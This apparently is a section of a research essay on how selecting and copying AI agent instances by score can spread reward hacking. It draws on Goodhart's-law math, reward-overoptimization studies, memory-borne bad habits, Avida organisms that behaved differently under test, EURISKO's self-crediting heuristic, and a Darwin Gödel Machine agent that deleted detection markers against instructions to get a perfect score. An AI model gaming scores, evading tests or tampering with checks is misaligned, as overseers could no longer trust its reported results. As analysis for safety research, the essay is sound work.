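Optimizing harder for an imperfect score can be harmless or disastrous, depending largely on how often very large errors occur. The distribution of errors has a light tail if large errors quickly become almost impossible, as extreme values do on a bell curve. It has a heavy tail if extreme errors stay common enough to matter, as extreme values do for personal wealth.

Suppose the usefulness of a large population follows a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. One allocator's scores equal each instance's usefulness plus an independent bell-curve error with the same spread. Another allocator's scores are accurate, except that one instance in 1,000 has a trick that adds 20 points to its score and is unrelated to the instance's usefulness. The table gives the mean usefulness of the instances each allocator keeps.

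| Share kept | Noisy scores | One in 1,000 has a trick |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 11.2 | 11.7 |
| Top 1% | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.4 | 10.0 |

With noisy scores, harder selection keeps helping. With the rare trick, selection works better at first and then fails completely, because the top 0.1% consists entirely of instances that have the trick, and these are only average at the work. Ordinary checks would favor the wrong score, since usefulness has a correlation of about 0.85 with the score that has the trick and only 0.71 with the noisy one. (A true heavy tail would have ever larger tricks at ever lower frequencies. With just one trick, still harder selection would start picking the most useful of the instances that have it.)

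A milder selection rule only delays this. Suppose an allocator keeps the higher-scoring half of its instances each week and replaces the rest with copies of them. If the copies are exact and scores don't change, after ten weeks every instance will descend from the top 1 in 1,024 of the original group.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyzes what happens to a goal under selection by a score that equals the goal plus an independent error. If both follow bell curves, the score loses its connection with the goal among the top candidates, but extremely slowly. If the goal has an upper limit and the error follows an exponential distribution, the goal improves up to a point and then stays level as selection gets stricter. If the error follows a power law, which has a heavy tail, the goal rises and then falls back to what it would have been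 without selection.

For errors with thick tails, they suggest a rough limit on how selective to be. If the correlation between score and goal is ρ, keeping a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. That limit is about half the candidates at a correlation of 0.9, and about 14% at 0.99. Safely picking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The repair fleet kept a tenth of its instances, so by this standard it would have needed a correlation of about 0.995.

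They also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how strongly past content shapes users' tastes. The measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. Among 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the best achieved 56,539 on the real goal, while the version with the highest measured score achieved 986. The model is deliberately simple, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't offer it as proof that this happens in practice.

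*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a similar result for a chooser that keeps everything whose measured usefulness is above a threshold, as the threshold rises without limit. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than usefulness, the survivors end up no more useful on average than the original population. This happens because a very large sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is usually due to just one of them, in this case the error. The survivors' average usefulness does grow without limit if the error has a very light tail and is independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit.

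They also checked two reward models to see which case applied. Both models' scores looked light-tailed on most of the tests, which is somewhat reassuring. But light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors, and the errors in real reward models are probably not independent of quality.

The independence assumption is the weak point in applying these results to an allocator, because instances that spend time gaming have less time for work. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. For bell curves, they show that the goal still rises without limit as long as it varies more than the error does. When the error varies more, a strong enough negative relationship between the two can make the goal fall instead. The last section's third population, in which the worst workers inflated most, loses usefulness although its errors have light tails.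 Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors go with low values of the goal, and there a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, the error has its thickest tail among the least useful candidates, and harder selection can make the goal worse without limit.

So selecting harder on measured usefulness is fairly safe when the measurement errors are light-tailed and mostly unrelated to actual usefulness. It becomes dangerous when a rare exploit can raise the score by a large amount, or when instances that game more do less useful work. Software seems a likely place for rare, large exploits, since a single bug in the scoring code could be worth more points than any amount of good work.

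### Overoptimization of reward models

The best measurements of this effect come from language models. Human judgments are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model to stand in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, optimized against the small ones, and watched what happened to the gold score. They measured the pressure by *d*, the square root of a statistical distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the original model's answers and the selected or retrained ones. The gold score followed

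*best-of-n: d(α − βd)*

*reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)*

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more pressure.

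Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to extremal failure, since regressional noise would have slowed the improvement without reversing it. They didn't expect their experiments to capture adversarial failure, because the models of the time, from the GPT-3 family, weren't capable of it. They warned that the formulas might not hold for models capable of it.

Those curves are four years old, but the pattern has lasted. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds it remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. In *SpecBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on long tasks, the gap between apparent and real success grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

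Real quality doesn't always decline as selection gets stronger, however. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible outcomes: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses the mathematics of extreme values to work out when adding more candidates keeps helping. Its early-stopping method improved accuracy on the datasets where reward hacking occurred, but not on those where accuracy rose steadily.

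A better judge can delay the decline in real quality or perhaps avoid it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a weak judge, whose verdicts matched a reference panel's 76–82% of the time, with a strong one, whose verdicts matched 92% of the time. Real quality peaked at step 200 of training with the weak judge, but with the strong judge it was still improving when training ended, so it is unknown whether it would have peaked later.

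Better judges need more information about what people want, and Aouad and colleagues estimated how much that information helps. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a gold model and used them to choose the best of up to 8,192 answers. The largest real gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theoretical model, doubling the ceiling on the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to about its fourth power, so a thousand comparisons would become a trillion. An allocator can still gain a lot from its first few thousand checks, but it shouldn't expect more checks to let it apply unlimited optimization pressure.

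In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a harsher conclusion about a single, extremely capable agent that pursues a fixed objective defined by outcomes. Under their conditions, almost any such objective leads to catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what they value. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still yields valuable results. This resembles stopping at the peak of Gao and colleagues' curve, though nobody would know in advance where the peak was.

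An overall average can hide harm in some tasks. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) used faulty checkers to choose among a robot's possible actions. Across all 60 test cases, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, about half the improvement that a perfect checker gave. But in one group of human-safety tasks, going from 30 candidates to 75 cut safe completion from 82% to 70%. The researchers picked out that group because it showed the effect strongly, so it isn't typical, but an allocator that judged its score by the overall average would have missed the drop.

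In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a small neural network learned from a faulty checker. The checker accepted more and more of the network's answers, a growing share of the accepted answers were hacks, and the share of correct answers eventually fell. Auditing more of the hacks at the start left fewer at the end.

In one recent experiment that resembles an allocator, however, later agents gamed their scores less often than earlier ones. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) selected agents by a numeric grade while they rewrote the software around them, then tested successive agents in the lineage on 38 cases from a kind of task that the grade didn't cover. The designers had deliberately separated the signal that agents optimized during their work from the grade that decided which agents survived. This separation may be why gaming declined, but the experiment doesn't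 identify which of the rewrites caused the change.

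## Whether copies of one AI differ in ways they pass on

A farmer can breed cows for milk because cows have different genes, but copies of one AI may not differ in any way they can pass on. Suppose an allocator starts 1,000 instances from one saved file and assigns them to repair work. Some will close more tickets than others because they draw easier faults or because language models choose their words partly at random, but neither cause changes the file. If the allocator deletes the 900 lowest scorers and starts 900 more instances from the same file, next week's instances will be no better or worse than this week's.

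The main objection to the third premise is that new instances all start with the same weights, the same instructions and an empty memory. This is the ordinary way to start another instance of an AI model, and the objection is correct for a fleet run this way. In the Price equation, the selection term would still be positive, since the survivors did score above average, but the transmission term would cancel it.

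The objection fails if the allocator copies the running instance instead of the original file. After a month of work, a repair instance may have stored notes on hundreds of faults, written its own tools and revised its instructions. A copy starts with all of these, including any note that silencing a warning closes the ticket. An exact copy is identical to the original when it is made, but the two can diverge as soon as they start work.

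### What can differ and be copied

*Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) lists four main things that AI agents now change about themselves: their parameters (the weights), memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps that the surrounding code puts the model through). Copies can also differ in the instructions and notes written for their successors.

| What differs | How faithfully a copy keeps it | How fast it changes |
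|---|---|---|
| Weights | Exactly | Only when a person or the agent retrains the model |
| Stored memory | Exactly, if the allocator copies the whole store, but the copy may look up different entries | After every task |
| Instructions | Exactly | Whenever a person or an instance edits them |
| Tools and surrounding code | Exactly, but the same tool may be unsafe in a new setting | Whenever an agent builds a tool or adjusts its workflow |
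| Notes for successors | Loosely, since each successor interprets them and may rewrite them | At every handover |

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) has the best measurements of such changes. The models tested are now more than a year old, and most of the tests concern safety, such as whether an agent refuses harmful requests, rather than gaming. But they show that agents pick up lasting differences through all four routes without anyone intending it.

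Two models became steadily less safe as their weights changed over 200 steps of training on coding tasks they had set themselves, according to a test repeated every ten steps. Shao and colleagues found that such a decline could occur even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate.

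A saved tool can carry a flaw from one task to the next. In 25 tests, an agent first did a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive, and could save the tool it had built. It then faced a similar job with a hidden danger, such as an archive crafted to reach files outside the intended folder. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second jobs went wrong. Only about half of these failures were clear cases of an inherited flaw. In the rest, the saved tool was sound but the agent used it carelessly.

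When the researchers told one model to assess the safety of outside code before adopting it, the share of malicious projects it refused rose from about 7% to 69%. Two instances with the same weights could therefore behave very differently because of a sentence or two in their instructions, and a copy would keep that text exactly.

The workflow experiment comes closest to an allocator, because only the version with the best score survived. An automatic search tried 20 rounds of changes to a coding agent's workflow, and the researchers kept the version that did best on programming problems. The agent's refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning workflow generated three answers and combined them, and it tended to favor the most detailed one, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous. The workflow may have been as good at programming as its score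 suggested, so the result isn't evidence of gaming. But nobody had selected for the drop in refusals, and every copy of the workflow would share it.

### Memory can change in a single round

Memory is probably the most important source of differences for the argument, because it changes after every task and can record which behavior earned a high score. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent over 100 rounds and tested it on ten queries every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when it abruptly became much less safe. According to the logs, some time in the previous ten rounds it had granted an unreasonable request for a refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

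Suppose a company ran two exact copies of that agent, and only one met the unreasonable customer. The copies would differ from then on. If the company then made more copies of the one with the higher ratings, including its memory, the habit of giving unnecessary refunds would spread. This would be gaming, because the refunds raise the rating by more than they help the company.

This was one simulated agent, so it is weak evidence of how often such habits arise. In a larger test, researchers wrote 40 histories in sales, service, medicine and finance and put them in the agents' memory. Each history contained a shortcut that had earned good feedback. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took actions that had succeeded before but now harmed the user or the company. Without the memories, none of the models did so. Telling the agents to treat the memories as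 references rather than rules lowered the average rate of harmful actions from 71.8% to 51.4%. The test shows that models will often follow a bad lesson once it is in memory, but not how often they would form one themselves.

Selection can also happen inside a single agent. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes agents that save their highly rated interactions and later retrieve the ones most similar to the current task. These memories vary, lead to later interactions that resemble them, and are kept according to their ratings. A memory of a profitable refund can lead to more refunds, and so to more such memories, without anyone copying the agent. If a fleet shares one memory store, the habit can reach every instance even if they all have identical weights.

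### How large fleets are run

Public information about large fleets of agents is scarce. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, is one of the fullest accounts. It covers the share of the company's AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Soni reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. A monitor screened every action in advance and blocked about one decision in 47,000.

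None of this shows that Anthropic allocates copies by score. The compute figures Soni reported show how computing power for AI research was split between safety work, which received about 6% in a sample week, and everything else, not how it was split among agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a second monitor that reviews agents' work afterwards and is meant to catch, among other things, behavior that develops gradually across several agents. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. Such checks would matter if an allocator were in use, but they aren't evidence that one exists.

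The clearest cases of agents or parts of agents multiplying by score are still research experiments, such as the workflow search and the research agents that rewrote their own software. There is good reason to doubt that any company's fleet meets all five premises today. But a company could meet the first and third just by keeping its agents' memories and starting new agents from whichever had scored best.

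### Error correction

An allocator could try to avoid this by keeping its instances identical. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give one reason to think that could work. They argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that institutions with advanced AI could keep the same values for an extremely long time. Such institutions could store complex values as digital data, preserve the data accurately with error correction, and protect it from large-scale damage by storing it in many places. Finnveden and coauthors think only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could interrupt this stability.

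The technical part of this claim is strong. Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks. If the allocator keeps three copies and restores the majority value, an error survives only if at least two copies flip, which has a probability of about three in a trillion. With five copies, at least three have to flip, and the probability falls to about one in 100 quadrillion. The calculation assumes the copies fail independently, which is the reason for storing them in different places.

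This deals with mutation in the biological sense, in which copying mistakes make offspring differ. But few of the differences described above are copying mistakes. The customer-service agent's memory of the refund was an accurate record of a real event, and error correction would have preserved it like any other file.

Accurate copying helps gaming spread. In the honest-and-gaming example, the ratio of gaming to honest instances grows by a factor of 1.2 each round because every copy keeps the habit. If one in five lost it each round, the factor would be only 1.2 × 0.8, or 0.96, and a small gaming lineage would shrink. Careless copying is no solution, because it would lose useful skills just as readily, but protecting instances from copying errors leaves the third premise intact.

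Error correction lets the allocator detect any change in an instance, however small, by comparing it with a stored original. But an instance that has learned to repair a new kind of fault will also differ from the original, so the comparison can't by itself separate gaming from learning. And if the allocator copies a changed instance because it scored well, that is intelligent action, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explicitly excluded from their claim.

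### Resetting to a saved state

The more direct defense is to erase the changes by regularly resetting copies to a saved state, as Shulman proposed for emulations. He had in mind armies, police forces and bureaucracies with perhaps billions of members who all had to keep the same loyalties. He also suggested that rival powers could admit one another's treaty inspectors if the inspectors regularly reverted to a saved state, because they could not then carry home secrets that would help in an attack.

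Adding resets to the honest-and-gaming example shows how well this could work. Suppose that every instance starts honest and that 0.1% of the honest instances take up gaming each round, perhaps because of something they encounter at work. The odds of gaming still grow by a factor of 1.2 a round. If *r* is the ratio of gaming to honest instances, then after one more round it is

*(1.2r + 0.001) ÷ 0.999*

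If no instances game the measure at first, about 2.5% do after 10 rounds and about 16% after 20. A full reset returns the share to zero, so resetting every 10 rounds keeps it at or below about 2.5%, and resetting every 20 rounds keeps it at or below about 16%. Without selection, new cases alone would have produced 1% after 10 rounds and 2% after 20, so most of the gaming after 20 rounds comes from copying.

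Frequent resets are therefore a strong defense, though their effect depends partly on how often honest instances take up gaming and how hard selection is. If 1% of honest instances took up gaming each round instead of 0.1%, gaming would reach about 22% of the population even with a reset every 10 rounds. The rate could easily be that high if the trick is obvious and each fresh instance soon rediscovers it. Gaming also spreads faster under harder selection. If only the top tenth were copied, as in the repair fleet, gaming would fill the population in four rounds, long before a reset in the tenth.

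The reset must also cover everything that carries the habit. If the allocator restores the weights but leaves a shared memory store or tool library in place, new instances can pick up the old habits from it as soon as they start. The saved state itself must be free of the habit, or each reset will copy it to every instance.

### What a reset throws away

Resets also erase learning. The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Shulman On Superorgs* that copying everything from one central mind could greatly reduce innovation. Copies working on different tasks adapt differently, and their minds may be hard to merge afterwards. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than that task's best specialist.

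Resets reduce usefulness even if every instance does the same work. Suppose a fresh instance needs five rounds to learn the fleet's software, and its usefulness and score are both 20% lower until then. Copies made between resets keep what the original has learned. The table gives averages over a full cycle.

| Reset every | Gaming share just before the reset | Average usefulness | Average score |
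|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rounds | 0.7% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 10 rounds | 2.5% | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 20 rounds | 16% | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 30 rounds | 55% | 9.3 | 9.9 |
| 40 rounds | 88% | 8.9 | 10.3 |
| Never | approaches 100% | approaches 7.0 | approaches 12.0 |

Resetting every five rounds almost eliminates gaming, but the fleet never gets to use what it has learned. Average usefulness is highest with a reset about every 22 rounds, by which time more than a fifth of the fleet is gaming. An allocator that maximized only average usefulness would therefore allow this much gaming to benefit from experience, and would allow more if instances took longer to learn.

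The allocator can't find this interval from the scores. The average score keeps rising as resets become rarer, partly because experienced instances work better and partly because more of them game the measure. An allocator that tuned its reset schedule to maximize the score would stop resetting and end up with the worst fleet in the table.

One compromise is to keep the best of what the instances have learned and discard the rest. Shulman allowed that if a job required knowledge that took a long time to acquire, the owner could take a new snapshot of a worker that had acquired it and make short-lived copies from that. He also suggested saving each emulation's state regularly and copying it from the moment of its peak productivity. But someone has to choose the worker and the moment, and if they choose by score, they are again selecting for whatever raises the score.

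Resets can spread gaming quickly when one snapshot becomes the whole fleet. Suppose the allocator resets every 10 rounds and makes the new saved state from an instance drawn at random from the top-scoring tenth. Only 2.5% of the population is gaming by then, but those instances all outscore the honest ones, so they make up a quarter of the top tenth. There is therefore a one in four chance that every instance in the next cycle will start out gaming. Over five cycles, the chance that gaming enters the saved state is about three in four, and later resets will then preserve it. If the allocator had chosen the highest scorer instead, gaming would have entered the saved state at the first reset.

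Hanson suggested that a market in emulations would probably settle on an efficient scale of training, with all the workers in some range of tasks copied from one intensively trained original. An allocator could similarly keep a separate saved state for each specialty. This would preserve more of the learning, and resets would still remove differences that developed within each specialty. But if the allocator gave more compute to whichever specialty scored best, or chose between rival saved states by score, it would be selecting among the saved states instead.

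The allocator could also keep an instance's knowledge and drop its habits. For example, it might save a description of how the software works but no advice on how to close tickets. Hanson doubted that a mind's values could easily be separated from the rest of it. Separation is easier for software agents than for emulated brains, because an agent's memories and instructions are often in text files that someone can read and edit. But useful lessons can have effects that are hard to see in the text. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through three rounds of ordinary software problems and summarize the strategies it had learned. With those strategies in its context, the same model refused only 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. A warning to treat the strategies only as references raised the figure to 66.9%. An allocator could therefore read every note it saved, find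 only sensible advice on software repair, and still pass on an unintended change in behavior.

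## Computer populations that gamed what was measured

Researchers have run programs that compete for computing time, copies or survival since at least the early 1980s, and some of these programs scored highly in ways their designers didn't want. The best evidence for the argument would be a case where a trick raised a program's score, programs with high scores multiplied, and the trick spread because the copies inherited it. Only some of the known cases fit that description. In others, a single program found or learned a trick and nothing multiplied, which shows that programs can find such tricks but not that selection spreads them.

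### EURISKO's self-crediting rule

EURISKO looked for new concepts in fields from number theory to chip design, and for new heuristics, or rules of thumb, to guide its own search. Douglas Lenat, the Stanford computer scientist who wrote the program, described it in *EURISKO* (1983). Each heuristic's record included a number called Worth, between 0 and 1,000. When many heuristics could apply to the same task, EURISKO preferred those with higher Worth, other things being equal. Lenat lists several such preferences, including one for rules that run quickly, so Worth probably had less influence than Miller and Drexler suggest in their summary. A successful operator could also have descendants, because one heuristic advised the program to try generalizing any operator it had often used successfully.

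One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited but couldn't see why it scored so high, so he monitored it. He found that whenever a new conjecture with high Worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The journalist George Johnson, who told the story in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), wrote that the heuristic performed no useful function, which would mean that nearly all of its score was unearned.

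Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent. The heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, which would have included any safeguard he added. He eventually moved a small part of the code into a protected layer that the rest of the program couldn't modify. The same access produced a second odd bug, a heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. It was machine-made too, and by luck it was one of the first that EURISKO deleted.

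H59 shows that a rating can entitle a useless rule to computing time, and that the trick may be very simple. Lenat doesn't report that H59 multiplied, so the case doesn't show a lineage of such rules taking over.

EURISKO did catch another heuristic that seemed relevant more often than it was. It had tried to generalize a successful heuristic, H12, by changing an "and" to an "or" in the quick test of whether H12 might apply to a task. The new version passed the quick test much more often, but it was truly relevant no more often than before. EURISKO detected this by applying a second, stricter test of relevance each time the new version passed the quick one. It deleted the new version and wrote several rules against similar changes. One of these rules, and a variant of another, became permanent. EURISKO had no equivalent check on which heuristic had really discovered a conjecture.

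Miller and Drexler discuss H59 under the heading "parasitic loops" and note that EURISKO kept finding ways to enter infinite loops when it ran for long periods. Johnson describes mutant heuristics that did little more than trigger themselves. In Miller and Drexler's account, such parasites can persist because the rest of the system bears almost all the loss of the processing time they use.

They thought Lenat's repair was limited, because a protected layer stops parasites only if it contains everything that assigns ratings, and a major part of the system can then no longer improve or adapt. They also expected that if heuristics couldn't reward themselves, groups of them would reward one another. They preferred to pay heuristics in a currency that the heuristics could transfer but not create.

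Protecting the scoring code wouldn't have prevented the gaming in the repair fleet. The instance that silenced warnings never touched the ticket counter, which correctly recorded every ticket the instance closed. An allocator should still keep its scoring code out of its instances' reach, since an instance that could edit its own ticket count could raise it without silencing any warnings.

### Fleets built from loopholes

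EURISKO also exploited rules that it couldn't edit, those of Traveller, a war game in which each player designed a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. EURISKO simulated battles between fleets, scored designs by whether they won, and modified the winners to produce later designs. After about every 12 hours of machine time, Lenat reviewed the results, removed heuristics he thought were invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the outcome.

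EURISKO's fleet won the national tournament in 1981, largely by exploiting oddities in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew. It also found that a tiny, very agile ship was almost impossible to hit. A losing player could leave that ship in front, repair the rest of the fleet behind it and start the battle again.

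The organizers changed the rules for 1982. Lenat (1983) writes in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* that the changes introduced more loopholes than they removed. Under one new loophole, a damaged ship could help its fleet by sinking itself, because its slowness would have lowered the whole fleet's agility. EURISKO won again. Lenat told Johnson that the organizers then said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time.

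Unlike H59, this is a case of selection, since winning designs were the starting point for new ones. Whether it is gaming depends on whose aims define usefulness. Lenat wanted to win the tournament, and he pointed out that finding loopholes was a perfectly good way to do that. By his standard, the fleets' scores were not inflated. If a navy had used the same simulator to choose real ships, almost all of the score gained from the 101-person crews would have been inflation. An allocator that tests instances in a simulation could also mistake high scores for usefulness, because the highest scorers may know a lot about the simulation and little about the work.

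### Avida's test environment

Avida is software that researchers use to study evolution. In it, small programs called digital organisms copy themselves, mutate and compete for space in a computer's memory. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of first-hand accounts by researchers, describes an Avida experiment in which the organisms evolved to behave differently when they were being tested.

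To stop the organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, the experimenter tested each new mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They passed the test, returned to the main population and multiplied quickly.

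These organisms could not have understood that they were being tested. A mutation that happened to make an organism copy itself slowly when it received those inputs protected it from deletion, and fast copying everywhere else spread the mutation. The process was entirely selection among copies, and no individual learned or planned anything.

Varying the inputs helped but didn't solve the problem. An organism that used the behavior that sped up its copying only half the time could still pass the test by luck and then copy itself faster in the main population. The experimenter finally succeeded by tracking copying speeds along whole lineages in the main population and deleting any organism that was faster than its ancestors.

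An allocator would create similar pressures if its test tickets were as easy to recognize as the short, tidy ones in the earlier example. If it deleted every instance it caught silencing warnings, it would favor instances that silenced them only on ordinary tickets.

The collection can't show how often this happens. Its contributors reported these cases because the results had surprised them, so experiments in which evolution did what the researcher expected would have been left out.

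### Population Based Training

Neural networks can also be copied according to their scores. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind trained between 10 and 80 networks at once. The networks had different hyperparameters, the settings that control how a network learns. One is the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the network's weights.

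At regular intervals, each network compared its performance with that of the others. In one version of the method, a network in the bottom fifth replaced its weights and settings with those of a random network in the top fifth. It then raised or lowered each copied setting by 20%, or drew a new value, and resumed training. The method doesn't need a central controller, because each training process can apply the rule by itself. But high scorers still take over hardware from low scorers, just as they would if an allocator had imposed the rule.

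This can spread a trait quickly. Suppose one network in a population of 50 has an advantage that always puts it at the top and that its copies inherit. On average, two networks will have the advantage after one round, then four, eight and 16. By then they fill the top fifth, so they gain ten places a round and make up the whole population after round eight.

The results were mostly good. Compared with training the same number of networks without copying, copying raised average performance from 93% to 106% of human level on a set of 3D navigation tasks, and from 147% to 181% on four Atari games.

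Jaderberg and colleagues also checked some of the gains on a measure that hadn't driven the copying. They selected translation networks by BLEU, which measures how closely a machine's translation matches human ones. The best score rose by 0.52 points on the texts used for selection and by 0.35 points on new texts, so about two thirds of the improvement carried over. Some loss is normal when selection favors lucky results, though the two sets of texts may also differ in difficulty. For networks that generated images, the researchers selected on one version of a quality score and reported another, to avoid overfitting to the reported version. Both rose by about 0.4 points, but they were closely related, so the second was a weak check on the first.

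When a network finds a good strategy by luck early in training, its copies inherit that strategy through its weights. *Population Based Training* counted this as a benefit because the whole population gained from one member's lucky exploration. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) found that population methods could improve performance significantly even without tuning the hyperparameters, so differences that arise during training are enough for selection to act on. If a network found an exploit by luck, the same procedure would spread it too.

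Jaderberg and colleagues sometimes used a statistical test to keep networks from copying others that had scored well by chance. A network copied another only if the other's last ten scores were significantly better. This filters out noise, but an exploit that works every time would pass the test easily.

### Selection for short-term gains

In *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) measured and largely removed Population Based Training's bias toward short-term gains. Good schedules for training image classifiers often keep the learning rate high for a long time and reduce it late. Reducing it usually raises accuracy immediately, but reducing it too early leaves the network worse in the end. Population Based Training copies whichever networks are most accurate at the time, so it spread early reductions.

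They ran the method on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. Every 2,400 training steps, the method gave networks in the bottom quarter the weights and learning rates of networks in the top quarter, then randomly changed the copied learning rates. The population's score was its accuracy on a validation set of images held back from training. The researchers then trained new networks from scratch on the learning-rate schedules each method had found and measured their accuracy on separate test images.

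| Method | Networks running at once | Best validation accuracy | Test accuracy with the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned schedule | 50 | 80.5% | 76.6% |
| Population Based Training | 50 | 75.8% | 71.7% |
| Improved version | 22 | 80.1% | 76.0% |
| Improved version | 50 | 80.6% | 76.5% |

This is probably the best-measured case of selection among copies favoring the wrong trait. Random changes gave some networks lower learning rates, those networks scored higher for a while, and other networks copied them. The networks had no information about the competition and could not plan for it. The measurement was also accurate, since a network that scored 70% classified about 70% of the validation images correctly. The error was using current accuracy as a proxy for accuracy at the end of training. Cutting the learning rate early raised current accuracy but lowered final accuracy, which makes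 it gaming under the definition used here.

The method also finished almost five points behind on validation accuracy, the measure it was selecting for. In the honest-and-gaming example, the mean score always rises because each type's score is fixed. Here a network's score depended partly on its past settings, and always copying the current leaders led to a lower score in the long run. An allocator that selects only for the highest current score can therefore do badly even on that score.

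The improved version divides the networks into several groups, one of which still competes on current accuracy. In the other groups, a network's rating depends on how quickly a test copy of it improves when trained with the settings of the next group down. A network that has sacrificed future progress for a quick gain should therefore get a low rating. When a test copy looks clearly better than the best network in the group below, the copy's weights replace that network's.

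This takes a lot of computing power. With 50 networks, 32 competed in the four groups and the other 18 were used for measuring, which took up more than a third of the hardware. But in this experiment, the improved version with only 22 networks, six of them measuring, gave much better results than the original method with 50.

The new rating is itself a stand-in for final accuracy. Dalibard and Jaderberg assume that the faster-improving of two similar networks, trained under similar settings, will end up better. The assumption worked well for these networks. It would be less safe for instances that could predict how the allocator measured improvement, since they could do poor work at first and then time their improvement to raise their rating.

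### The Darwin Gödel Machine

More recent populations consist of AI agents that rewrite their own software. The Gödel machine was a theoretical program that would change its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests. The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. An agent reads the logs of its own test performance, proposes an improvement and edits its code to produce a new agent. The new agent then takes a coding benchmark and joins an archive if it runs and can still edit code.

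An agent's chance of being chosen as the parent of the next one is roughly proportional to its score, but falls as it has more children, so that the system also explores less popular designs. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of being chosen. The language model's weights never change, so all the heritable differences are in the code around it.

After 80 rounds, the success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of tasks that involve changing existing software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, but the comparisons between agents still hold. The system outperformed both a version in which the original agent made all the modifications and one that always built on the latest agent.

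Much of this improvement was probably real. Zhang and colleagues found that the new features, which included better editing tools and ways to manage long inputs, also helped with other models, benchmarks and tasks. That would be unlikely if the agents had only learned to exploit one test. This is a good example of how selecting by score can produce real improvement when the instances differ mainly in usefulness.

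However, Zhang and colleagues also reported an agent that satisfied a metric without solving the problem. They had asked the system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. The scoring function detected these claims by looking for certain markers in an agent's logs. Despite instructions not to change the markers, one agent removed them and got a perfect score. H59 had similarly altered the records that determined its rating.

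This agent came from a system that selects by score, but a language model wrote the change, so selection only had to keep the trick, not find it by blind trial. That could make gaming spread faster. In one of EURISKO's tasks, simulated animals hardly evolved when their mutations were random, but evolved quickly once heuristics guided them. A language model that has read the scoring logs is a much better guide than those heuristics were, both to honest improvements and to tricks.

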